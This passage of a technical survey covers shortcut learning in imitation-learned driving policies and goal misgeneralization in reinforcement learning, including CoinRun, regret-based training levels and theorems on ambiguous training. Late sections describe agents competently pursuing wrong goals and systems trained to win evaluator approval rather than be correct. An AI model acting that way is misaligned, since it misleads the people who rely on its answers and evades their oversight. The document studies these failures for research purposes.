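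### Searching for the causes by acting

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues proposed was to train policies that use different subsets of the inputs, then find out which works best in practice. Each of $n$ input variables either influences the expert or does not, so there are $2^n$ possible subsets. A single network can represent them all. It computes

$$f(X\odot G,\;G),$$

where $X$ is the list of inputs, $G$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which inputs to keep, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists item by item. During training, the program chooses $G$ at random for each example, so the network learns to act with any subset.

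The program then tries different subsets of the variables in the task itself and records the total reward for each attempt. Thirty variables give about a billion subsets, far too many to try. The program therefore treats each variable as adding or subtracting a fixed amount of reward, estimates these 30 amounts by linear regression, and increasingly favours subsets with high estimated reward. On MountainCar and Hopper, this identified the correct inputs within tens of attempts.

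Recordings alone would not have been enough to tell the real causes of the expert's action from the previous action. On MountainCar, the two real causes shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with the expert's action, and the previous action shared 0.65, so the amount of shared information did not distinguish them. A common statistical test rules out a variable if it no longer helps to predict the action once the preceding state and action are known. None of the three variables added more than 0.03 bits. The car's current state follows from the preceding state and action, so the test would wrongly rule out even the real causes.

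Images are harder because a single pixel has no fixed meaning. For the Atari games, the researchers first trained another network to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, each ideally describing a separate feature. In *Pong*, their method kept the features for the ball and paddles and discarded the one for the number added to the screen. In *Pong* and *UpNDown*, it performed as well as a policy trained on compressed screens without the added number, but compression itself had reduced performance somewhat.

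The method depends on that separation. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's variables together, the reward fell from −137 to −145. The method also requires either running the candidate policies or asking an expert about the situations where they disagree. Asking an expert worked on the two simpler tasks but not on the Atari games. Running the candidate policies on a real car would mean driving with some that ignore pedestrians.

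### Hiding the car's past

ChauffeurNet's inputs included a trail of the car's positions over the previous eight seconds. Bansal and colleagues warned that such a network might learn to stop at a stop sign only when the trail showed the car already slowing down. In the recordings, the human driver always started to slow, but a network driving on its own would never get that cue and so would never stop.

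To prevent this, the researchers removed the trail from half the training examples, leaving only the car's current position. They tested the final network in simulation, in 20 scenes with and without stop signs and 20 with and without other vehicles. It behaved correctly in all of them, which is good evidence that it responded to the signs and vehicles themselves. The researchers did not report results for a version trained with the trail always present, so it is unclear how much removing the trail contributed.

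Hiding the trail during training forces a network to learn to act without it, but the network can still rely on the trail when it is visible, as it always is on the road. This may be why related methods gave mixed results elsewhere. De Haan and colleagues trained a policy on random subsets of the inputs, then tested it with all of them. This helped on MountainCar and Hopper, but in only one of the three Atari games. Wen and colleagues randomly hid parts of the past observations in six simulated robot tasks, and rewards fell in five of them.

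### Cars that stop and never restart

Even a network that receives only one image can learn the shortcut if it also receives the car's speed. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained such networks in the CARLA simulator. In the training recordings, a car stopped at a red light almost always stayed still at the next step. The networks learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, and some cars stopped and never moved again. The researchers called this the inertia problem.

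More training data sometimes made the problem worse. The table compares networks trained on 10 and 100 hours of driving in one simulated town, then tested in another town with new weather. A drive timed out if the car did not reach its destination within the time limit, often because it had stopped and never restarted.

| Test in a new town and weather | 10 hours | 100 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
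| No traffic: completed | 90.7% | 55.3% |
| No traffic: timed out | 4.0% | 42.0% |
| Moderate traffic: completed | 56.7% | 42.7% |
| Moderate traffic: timed out | 6.0% | 28.0% |

Codevilla and colleagues also counted failed drives in which the car had not tried to accelerate for at least eight seconds before the time limit. These failures became more common as the amount of training data increased.

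The network trained on 100 hours had learned to stay still without reliably learning to stop at red lights. In the new town and weather without traffic, it crossed 78% of lights on red, compared with 64% for the network trained on 10 hours, so caution at red lights does not fully explain the stationary cars.

The effect of extra data was less consistent in other conditions. In the training town without traffic, timeouts rose from 1.3% of drives with 10 hours of training data to 2.3% with 100. In the new town with familiar weather, they fell from 12.7% to 7.7%. Retraining the same network from a different random start could also change its behaviour considerably, making one version crash more and another stop more. The results therefore do not show that more data is always harmful. All 100 hours came from one town, so the extra recordings added many examples of standing still but little information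 about what lights and streets look like elsewhere.

As a partial remedy, the researchers trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image while it learned to drive. The image-processing layers then had to represent visible signs of how fast a car should go, such as free space or the state of a traffic light. In the new town and weather, the added training raised the share of completed drives from 66% to 90% without traffic, from 54% to 56% in moderate traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still failed to restart.

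*Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a network that first predicts whether the car should be moving, then uses that prediction to choose the controls. This network had far fewer such failures, though some remained at traffic lights. The paper suggests that other traffic can free a stuck car, because a vehicle pulling away ahead gives the network a new cue to accelerate. The results in the table are mixed. In moderate traffic, the network trained on 100 hours timed out less often, partly because more drives ended in collisions before the time limit, but the network trained on 10 hours timed out slightly more often.

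ChauffeurNet's developers removed recordings in which the car stood still for a long time. This left fewer examples in which copying past motion succeeds, but examples of the car starting to move were still rare.

### Removing what the network knows about its last action

Wen and colleagues looked for copycat policies in six simulated robot tasks. They gave the policies the robot's joint positions at two successive moments but withheld the jo
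speeds, which the expert could observe. They then trained a separate small network to predict each robot's next action from its previous nine actions alone.

The clones' actions were easier to predict than the expert's in every task. For the simulated humanoid, the average squared prediction error was 0.693 for the expert and 0.018 for the clone. Clones that repeated themselves more relative to the expert tended to perform worse. One walking robot fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some clones of a running robot never left their starting position.

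Adding a past observation still improved rewards in five of the six tasks, because a single set of joint positions does not show which way the robot is moving. Discarding the history would therefore remove both the shortcut and information the policy needs.

The researchers' solution was to remove only the part of the history that reveals the old action and is irrelevant to the new one. An encoder $E$ turns the observations into a shorter list of numbers, $e_t$, from which a second network $F$ chooses the action. A third network, the adversary $D$, receives $e_t$ and the expert's correct current action $a_t$, and tries to recover the previous action $a_{t-1}$. Training solves

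$$\min_{E,F}\;\max_{D}\;\; \mathcal L\bigl(F(e_t),a_t\bigr)-\alpha\,\mathcal L\bigl(D(e_t,a_t),a_{t-1}\bigr),$$

where $\mathcal L$ measures prediction error and $\alpha$ sets the importance of defeating the adversary. The adversary improves its guesses, while the encoder learns to make them fail.

If the previous and current actions are similar, removing everything about the previous one from $e_t$ would also remove what $F$ needs to choose the current one. The adversary therefore receives the current action as an input. Information shared by the two actions then doesn't help it predict the previous one, so training doesn't push the encoder to remove that information. The full method also adds noise to $e_t$ and penalizes the encoder for passing on unnecessary detail.

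| Average reward | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clone, one moment | 275 | 363 | −38 |
| Clone, two moments | 293 | 592 | 820 |
| Two moments, full method | 1,086 | 1,296 | 1,250 |
| DAgger, 1,000 expert queries | 1,120 | 2,170 | 1,270 |
| Expert | 1,780 | 2,428 | 1,336 |

The method more than tripled the clone's reward on Hopper without new demonstrations. It helped the humanoid much less, which scored 671 against the expert's 4,963, but even DAgger with 500,000 queries reached only 812 there.

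On Hopper, a version with only the adversary had about ten times the ordinary clone's squared error on held-out demonstrations, 0.0095 against 0.0009. But it earned more than twice the reward, 683 against 293, so choosing between them by open-loop error would have selected the copycat policy, which performed worse.

Wen and colleagues acknowledged that their method had not yet significantly improved performance with image inputs. This matters for driving, where the relevant history is usually in the camera images.

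### Wrong causes or feedback

Spencer and colleagues accept that policies often learn to repeat their last action, but they dispute that this is a causal problem. They attribute the repetition to distribution shift that the policy itself causes, made worse because its action feeds directly into its next input. For example, a mistaken decision to brake makes the policy more likely to brake again.

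Their argument turns on the meaning of a confounder, a common cause of two variables that can make one seem to influence the other. De Haan and colleagues had identified the previous state and action as the confounder. But in their experiments, Spencer and colleagues reply, the learner could observe every relevant variable. In that case

$$P\bigl(a_t\mid \mathrm{do}(s_t)\bigr)=P\bigl(a_t\mid s_t\bigr),$$

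where $\mathrm{do}(s_t)$ means that an experimenter puts the expert in situation $s_t$ instead of waiting for it to arise. The expert would act the same way in both cases. With enough recordings of every situation and a sufficiently flexible network, cloning would therefore learn the right action even with the previous action as an input.

On this account, the policy fails because important situations are rare in the recordings, so mistakes there add little to the total error. In the traffic-light example, one step in 600 shows a car stopped at a green light after braking on the previous step. A policy that copies its previous action spends half its time in that situation, 300 times as often as the expert. This puts the example between the easy and hard regimes that Spencer and colleagues described. Their reweighting method would give that step about 300 times its normal weight. Copying would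 then no longer look accurate, even if the previous action remained an input.

They also repeated some standard robot tasks with long training and, for the robots, larger networks. Each clone learned from 25 demonstrations.

| Average reward | Expert | Clone | Clone with previous action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,515 | 4,388 | 4,338 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 | 4,451 |
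| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 | 2,919 |

The previous action made almost no difference in the first two tasks. It may have done some harm in the other two, but the results varied too much from run to run to be sure. These results count against the idea that the extra input always ruins a policy. They are weaker evidence about cars, because the learners in these tasks could observe the full state, including speeds.

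For tasks with missing information, Spencer and colleagues pointed to results from Wen and colleagues, whose method without the adversary often did about as well as DAgger. This holds in several tasks when DAgger has 100 expert queries. But with 1,000 queries, DAgger scored 2,170 on Walker2d, compared with 962 for the method without the adversary, and 1,120 on Hopper, compared with 473.

Both accounts predict that a copycat will match recordings well but drive badly, and that expert labels from the learner's own driving will help, so those observations cannot settle the dispute. A better test would keep the previous action as an input and add many varied recordings of the rare moments when the right action changes. If the problem is feedback and poor coverage, the policy should then drive well. If relying on the wrong cause is a problem in itself, the policy should still fail under a new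 kind of change, such as a delay in the controls, while a policy trained without the previous action still drives well.

The results from 100 hours of CARLA driving are not such a test, because the additional hours covered the same town and the failures were worst where both the streets and the weather were unfamiliar.

Both sides agree that even unlimited recordings may not be enough if the expert reacts to something the learner cannot observe. For example, if a driver brakes for a cyclist seen through the side window, the camera may not show the cyclist. In the recordings, the driver's previous braking is real evidence that a cyclist is there, but when the network drives, its own previous braking shows only that it decided to brake. An experiment could test this by adding the missing view. If the network then stopped copying itself, hidden information was responsible. The feedback account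 seems to better explain the copying in simple tasks where everything is visible, while a camera-driven car probably suffers from both problems.

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, put both kinds of problem into one model. They write the recorded action as

$$a_t=\pi_E(s_t,u_t)+\varepsilon_t ,$$

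where $u_t$ is information that only the expert has and $\varepsilon_t$ is a disturbance that neither the expert nor the learner observes. A gust of wind, for example, might push a vehicle's controls for a second or two. The learner needs the history to infer $u_t$, but recent history also reveals part of $\varepsilon_t$, so ordinary cloning learns to reproduce the gust as if the expert had intended it.

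If a disturbance lasts fewer than $k$ steps, the history up to step $t-k$, written $h_{t-k}$, contains no information about the current one. The method therefore looks for a policy $\pi$ whose errors cannot be predicted from that older history:

$$\mathbb E\bigl[a_t-\pi(h_t)\mid h_{t-k}\bigr]=0 .$$

The policy can still use the full history $h_t$ when it acts. Shao and colleagues found that the method worked better than earlier causal methods in simulated tasks, including robot control. It becomes less reliable as disturbances last longer, because older history gives less information about the present. The method also assumes that disturbances add to the intended action. A driver's whole decision to brake for an unseen cyclist would count as hidden information, which the learner can recover only to the extent that it can be inferred from the history.

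### Planning without a camera

The same shortcut affected how researchers compared much larger driving systems. Many tested their planners on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, by measuring the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a simple network that received the car's past path, speed and similar data but no camera images or laser measurements, so it could not detect a pedestrian or a red light. Yet its average error was about 20% lower than that of planners that processed the scene.

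Part of the reason is that speed errors add up over time. If a planner's speed estimate is off by one metre per second, its predicted position will be off by three metres after three seconds, even if it interprets the scene perfectly. A planner that is given the correct speed and simply predicts that the car will continue as before can be very accurate, except when the driver responds to something new.

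*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reached a similar conclusion with a planner called Ego-MLP, which used the car's current motion but not its past path. The only existing camera-based planners that matched Ego-MLP also received the car's motion in their planning component. According to the paper, the unbalanced mix of situations in nuScenes made the car's motion a shortcut.

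These results show that a good nuScenes score was poor evidence that a planner used its cameras, though some planners with good scores may have used them. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop tests, arguing that the problem is the choice of test situations and measures. It reports open-loop results with and without the car's own motion as an input, and separately for straight driving and turns. It also tests its planner in closed loop. The open-loop comparisons can expose a planner that merely extrapolates from past motion, but the planner's mistakes still don't affect the recorded images.

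Copying past motion may not explain every gap between a network's open-loop scores and how well it drives. In the 2026 tests of turns described earlier, small heading errors accounted for many of the failures.

### Steering for the next point on the route

A shortcut can also help a car recover. Many planners in CARLA receive a target point, a location further along the intended route, instead of a command such as "turn right". *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) found that when such a planner reached a situation unlike its training data, it tended to steer straight toward the nearest target point. Since that point lay on the route, this often returned the car to its lane after it had drifted out.

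The geometry resembles pure pursuit, the method Pomerleau used to label his shifted images, but Pomerleau chose the distance to the target, whereas these planners have to use whatever point comes next. On a bend with a radius of 50 metres, a straight line to a point 10 metres away leaves the curve by about 25 centimetres. If the point is 50 metres away, the line cuts across the inside of the bend by almost seven metres, enough to leave the road. The paper reports that distant target points caused catastrophic steering errors.

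With closely spaced target points, a planner could therefore seem to have learned to recover using its cameras when it was only following the points. Testing it with the points further apart, on the same road and from the same starting position, would show which it was doing. The researchers also returned to shifted and rotated training images, which can teach a network to recover using its view of the road.

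## Goal misgeneralization and how far the steering failures resemble it

A planner that cuts across a bend to reach its next target point steers accurately, but to the wrong place. AI safety researchers worry about a similar failure, called goal misgeneralization, in more capable systems.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defined goal misgeneralization for agents that learn from rewards. It occurs when an agent trained on a reward $R$ earns little of $R$ in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to be optimizing a different reward, $R'$.

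Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the definition to any learning system. A system misgeneralizes its goal if, in a new setting, it has the abilities that the intended goal requires but fails to achieve that goal, and achieves another goal that also fitted its training. It has an ability if a little tuning brings the ability out much faster than training from scratch would. A goal is any task that the behaviour can be viewed as performing well, whether or not the system represents the goal internally or desires to reach it.

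In goal misgeneralization, the reward is right but the system scores badly on it, whereas a system with a wrongly specified reward scores well on the reward as written but does something its designers did not want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example of a wrongly specified reward, in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at being correct.

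Goal misgeneralization also differs from a plain loss of competence. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order, sometimes with an expert bot showing the way. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still moved skilfully around the obstacles, but it followed the bot and was repeatedly penalised. It scored far worse than a random policy, even though its inputs included its own past rewards.

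### A coin at the end of every level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward, and hitting an obstacle is fatal.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 varied levels, each with the coin against the wall at the right end. When they then moved the coin to random reachable places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

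Counting how often the agent gets the coin understates the failure, because the coin often lies in the agent's path. In the replication *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference may come from better dodging. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible and found that their agent scored almost the same. But Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see it would have, so the coin may have had some influence.

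Slightly varying the coin's position in training removed most of the problem. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels. Shah and colleagues varied its position only within the last 20% of each level, and their agent then collected coins wherever they were placed.

In the original training, the agent could have learned to go to the end wall rather than to move right, since both rules led to the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time. The training method also produces a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin from the part that chooses actions.

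In another game, the agent collected keys and earned a reward for each chest it opened. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was valuable. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

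### The coin and the grass

ALVINN's failure on the highway has much in common with the CoinRun result, but the two differ most in what happened after the change.

| | CoinRun agent | ALVINN on the highway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training signal | Reward for the coin | A person's steering and calculated corrections |
| Training situations | 100,000 varied levels | About two miles of one road |
| More reliable cue | The coin | The painted lines |
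| Cue it relied on | The direction "right" | The roadside grass |
| Behaviour when the cues separated | Ran competently to the end | Swerved until the driver took over |
| Change that helped | Coin moved in 2% of levels | One feature altered in about 75% of images |

In both cases, two rules fitted the training data about equally well, and the network learned the one that was probably easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to prefer a substitute goal that depends on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. An agent can run right without searching for a small coin, and a large dark triangle is easier to detect than a thin line.

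Rare counterexamples had little effect in the calculation about grass and bridges, but in CoinRun 2% was enough to change what the agent learned. One likely reason is that an agent that goes to the coin does just as well on ordinary levels, whereas ignoring the grass meant giving up a useful cue. CoinRun may also have been an easy case. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, it kept relying on the cheese's usual location until they had spread the cheese over a fairly large region.

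The most obvious difference is that ALVINN copied a driver and received no reward. That alone does not rule out goal misgeneralization, because Shah and colleagues' definition covers systems trained by imitation. The robot policies that went for a can of Coke when told to move a spoon were also trained by imitation, and they come much closer than ALVINN to competently doing the wrong task.

Reinforcement learning removes one of ALVINN's problems because the agent trains on situations that its own actions produce. DAgger adds the same kind of training to cloning. The CoinRun agent trained this way and still ran past the coin.

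An agent can also create the situation that exposes its wrong goal. In a grid game built by Shah and colleagues, the agent collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. It trained on 25-step games, where monsters were almost always present. In 200-step games, it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step games had experienced play without monsters, and it behaved correctly. The first agent caused its own distribution shift, as a steering system can, but it did so by playing well rather than by making errors.

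ALVINN did no planning, and the CoinRun agent may not have planned either. The CoinRun agent was also a network that turned a single image into an action, without any memory, and Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments do not show an agent that has learned to search for ways to reach a goal. However, the CoinRun agent's training rewarded actions that led to success many steps later, whereas ALVINN's training scored each image separately.

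The swerve at the bridge is the strongest reason not to call ALVINN's failure goal misgeneralization. Pomerleau described the effect of situations missing from training as "erratic driving". Langosco and colleagues list varied training as a precondition for goal misgeneralization, since an agent needs it to learn abilities that still work when conditions change. ALVINN's few minutes of training on one highway did not provide that variety.

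### The network that followed the rails

Pomerleau also trained a network to drive on a road beside a railway. The road was so poorly defined that a camera pointing straight ahead captured no consistent features for the network to use, so he turned the camera slightly until the rails came into view, then drove parallel to them. In about four minutes, the network learned to steer so that the rails stayed at a particular position and angle in the image.

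One could say the network's goal is to follow the road, stay parallel to the rails, or keep two lines in place in an image. All three descriptions fit the training drive. They would imply different steering if the rails curved away from the road, or if someone knocked the camera out of position.

Pomerleau did not report such a test. If the network had smoothly followed the rails off the road, it would have looked much like the CoinRun agent running past the coin. But Pomerleau had chosen the rails as the cue, so relying on something beside the road counted as success here, though it counted as failure on the highway with essentially the same training procedure. Whether the result is a shortcut depends on what the designer wants and where the van will drive next, and neither can be determined from the network's weights.

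Shah and colleagues' definition is hard to apply to such a simple system. The network performed the task of staying parallel to the rails, so it had that goal in their sense. It is less clear that it had the ability to follow an ordinary road, because ALVINN could learn a new road from scratch in a few minutes, and tuning the railway network for one might not have been much faster.

Langosco and colleagues propose a more formal test, which compares two explanations of a path $\tau$. One treats the system as an agent pursuing some unknown goal, and the other treats it as a device that follows a fixed rule from observation to action. The path counts as goal-directed if

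$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau),$$

where each side averages over many possible goals or rules. They tried this on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. A path to the place where the goal used to be counted as an agent's with probability 0.9999. For a policy that wandered at random unless it came across a memorized route, the probability was only 0.07.

But the devices in that test could respond only to the type of square in front of them. ALVINN was also a fixed rule, which turned images into steering, and the CoinRun agent was a fixed rule too, apart from some randomness in its actions. If the test included rules that complex, its result would depend on how probable they were assumed to be at the start. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that these starting probabilities are hard to choose and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

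A more modest use of the word "goal" is to predict behavior. Describing the CoinRun agent's goal as "move right" correctly predicted that it would pass through the wall, and "stay parallel to the rails" predicts that the railway network would follow a bend in the track. "Keep the grass in its usual place" predicts very little about how the highway network would steer on a bridge with no grass, so calling it a goal adds nothing to a description of the cue that the network used.

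### Another name for shortcut learning?

One view is that goal misgeneralization is ordinary shortcut learning in a system that acts. In both cases, the training data fit more than one rule, and the system learns an unintended one. Shah and colleagues partly support this view, writing that misleading cues in image classification can be seen as goal misgeneralization. In one of their examples, a classifier was more likely to label a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. They suggest that its goal was to detect rulers. If so, steering by the edge of the grass seems to count as a goal too.

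The opposing view is that retained competence makes goal misgeneralization a distinct and more dangerous failure. Langosco and colleagues argue that an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a capable one can use its abilities to cause arbitrarily bad outcomes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) adds that the shortcut in goal misgeneralization is a substitute reward, whereas in shortcut learning it is a substitute way of acting. The railway network shows how hard it can be to tell from a system's behaviour which kind of shortcut it has learned.

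The agent that followed the misleading bot is good evidence for the second view. It would have scored about zero if it had got stuck, but it navigated skillfully and collected one penalty after another. CoinRun is weaker evidence because the agent only missed a coin. An agent that had lost its skill would probably have died on an obstacle and missed the coin too.

ALVINN suggests that competent failures are not always more harmful than incompetent ones. When it suddenly swerved beside a concrete barrier, it had lost competence, and the swerve was dangerous enough for the driver to take over. A network that smoothly followed the wrong verge might have given the driver more time. Competence makes a failure worse mainly in tasks where doing nothing, or acting at random, is fairly safe.

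Competence can also make the failure harder to notice, because a policy that heads confidently for the wrong place may not show the confusion that Pomerleau's simplest detector was built to detect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a related warning from Ngo and colleagues that making an agent's abilities more robust without correcting its goal could make the outcome worse.

The steering failures and goal misgeneralization seem to share a cause, reliance on a cue that worked in training, but differ in outcome. ALVINN's reliance on grass is an early and unusually well-measured example of that cause. At the bridge, however, the network did not competently pursue any goal, and the term "goal misgeneralization" is useful for cases where a system competently pursues the wrong one.

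### Choosing training levels by regret

If a few counterexamples can correct a goal, developers need to know how many are enough and how to find them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied this with maze games in which a mouse looks for cheese. When the cheese is in the top left corner, reaching it also means reaching the corner, so the maze cannot show whether a policy is pursuing the true goal, the cheese, or a proxy goal, the corner. The researchers call a level "distinguishing" if a policy could pursue the proxy perfectly and still do badly on the true goal, which is usually possible when the cheese is somewhere else.

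Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels are distinguishing and the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If training can stop at any policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, it can stop at this policy when $\alpha\le\varepsilon$. With 1% distinguishing levels, a mouse that always runs to the corner may be only 0.01 below the best possible average score.

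Perfect training would eliminate this proxy, unlike the reliance on grass, because going to the cheese is at least as good in every level.

The proposed remedy is to choose levels by regret, the gap between the best possible result and the policy's own. If $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, its regret there is

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

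An adversary picks the mixture of levels $\Lambda$ with the highest average regret, and training looks for the policy that does best against it:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\Lambda}\;G(\pi;\Lambda).$$

A policy that can see the whole level could play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every mixture of levels, including the mixture it meets in deployment. This guarantee does not depend on $\alpha$, because the adversary can choose a distinguishing level no matter how rare such levels are.

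Choosing the levels with the lowest scores would not work as well. An adversary could pick mazes where walls enclose the cheese, and the policy would learn nothing from them. Those mazes have zero regret, since no policy could do better.

In practice, the adversary is a program that keeps a store of levels. It samples new levels from the ordinary training mixture, estimates the current policy's regret on each, and keeps the ones with the highest estimates. The policy trains only on levels from the store. As long as the mouse always runs to the corner, a maze with the cheese elsewhere has high regret, so it stays in the store and the policy trains on it repeatedly. Once the mouse has learned to go to the cheese, regret on that maze falls and other levels replace it. A more advanced method, ACCEL, also makes small changes to stored levels, which can turn one rare maze into many similar ones.

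The experiments used three games. The last column gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed to avoid goal misgeneralization, when it sampled levels at random from a fixed mixture.

| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
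| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

When 1% of the levels in Cheese in the Corner were distinguishing levels, every regret-based method produced agents that learned the true goal, and ordinary training did not. ACCEL with exact regret values performed best and was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

Those exact values came from a program that solved each maze, which is rarely possible for a realistic task. The practical alternative was to estimate regret by subtracting the current policy's average score on a level from the best score any policy had reached there during training. In Keys and Chests, this estimate made ACCEL perform worse than random sampling. Chests were scarce in the distinguishing levels, so policies seldom scored high there by chance. The best recorded score was therefore too low,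 and it led to an underestimate of regret on those levels.

Regret also cannot raise the weight of a level that never appears, so the methods failed when the training mixture contained no distinguishing levels, unless ACCEL's changes could create one. Pomerleau's structured noise avoided the same limit by creating the missing cases. It was also roughly equivalent to choosing levels on which the current policy does badly, because it tended to disturb the features that the network was using.

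The method also assumes that the reward is correct in rare levels. If it is wrong there, choosing levels by regret can give the error far more influence on training. Pomerleau had a similar worry that training a network on cases where it disagreed with the driver would teach it the driver's lapses.

### When training data cannot settle the goal

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for the case with no counterexamples. Training is ambiguous between two goals if they have exactly the same best policies under every set of conditions used in training. Friedl and colleagues proved that ambiguous training may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal under new conditions, provided that the two goals lead to very different behaviour there and the training method does not favour some agents that perform perfectly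 in training over others.

More data from the same conditions cannot help, so the developers have to add different conditions or use a training method that favours the intended goal. The theorem does not establish how likely a system is to learn the wrong goal, and real training methods favour some goals over others.

The ambiguity can be in the feedback as well as in the surroundings. Suppose developers reward a system for answers that an evaluator judges correct. If the evaluator never makes a mistake in training, giving the true answer and giving the answer the evaluator would accept earn the same reward. The two goals lead to different answers on questions that are too hard for the evaluator. Friedl and colleagues proved that perfect feedback in training therefore does not guarantee an honest system. The result is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict,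 because every fully capable agent then gives the evaluator's answer instead of its own best judgement.

A few counterexamples change the question from whether training can find the right goal to how long it takes. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, analysed an idealized learner that weighs each policy's regret against its complexity. Complexity here means, roughly, how precisely the network's weights must be set to produce the policy. If the better policy is more complex by $\delta\lambda$ and has lower regret by $\delta G$, the learner switches to it after about $n^*$ episodes, where

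$$\frac{n^*}{\ln n^*}=\frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}.$$

As an invented example, suppose the difference in complexity is 10, and running to the corner adds a regret of 1 in each counterexample and nothing otherwise. The regret gap is then the share of counterexamples. The switch comes after about 650 episodes if that share is 10%, after 9,100 if it is 1%, and after 117,000 if it is 0.1%. Rare counterexamples therefore delay the right goal but don't rule it out, provided the network can represent it. Consistent with this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that training for much longer made random sampling slightly more robust in Cheese on a Dish.

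The formula is for the idealized learner, and nobody has proved that ordinary training follows it. Elliott and colleagues tested its general prediction in an open 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random location in the rest. In one run, the policy first moved up or left with equal probability wherever the cheese was. It then learned to pass through the cheese on its way to the corner when it could, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. Regret fell in steps as the estimated complexity rose. The mouse first learned to head for the corner even though the cheese was usually somewhere else, and a shorter training run could have ended with that policy.

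Neither theory predicts which goal an agent will learn when several fit its training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied this by training 108 agents to reach objects in a maze, such as a red cross. Some trained on one goal object and others on two in sequence. The researchers then had each agent choose between two objects in 276 pairings, most of which it had never seen.

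The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and in 89.73% of the pairings not used to fit the scores, they correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour. After training on the second goal, agents also kept some preference for features of the first, even when the second goal did not include them.

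They explain these patterns with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed target, and more noticeable features gain more of that value. For example, suppose a cross gains value four times as fast as any colour, and the target is 1. After training on a red cross, "cross" is worth 0.8 and "red" 0.2. If the next goal is a black cross, "cross" already supplies 0.8, so only 0.2 remains to be learned. "Cross" rises to 0.96 and "black" to 0.04. Given a choice between a red ring and a black ring, this agent would tend to choose the red one, although its most recent goal was black.

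The same mechanism might help explain why ALVINN made little use of the painted lines. Once the network had learned to use the grass to remove most of its steering error, using the lines as well could reduce the error only a little further.

The model used the same 57 parameters for all 298 agents and predicted their choices better than the simpler alternatives. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so the order probably had a fairly small effect overall. Each agent was also trained only once, and all of them used the same type of network.

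It is still hard to predict which features will be most noticeable to an agent. Langosco and colleagues trained a similar network to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape, which is the opposite of the usual pattern in Brown and Young's mazes.

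## Language-model agents and the remedies borrowed from driving

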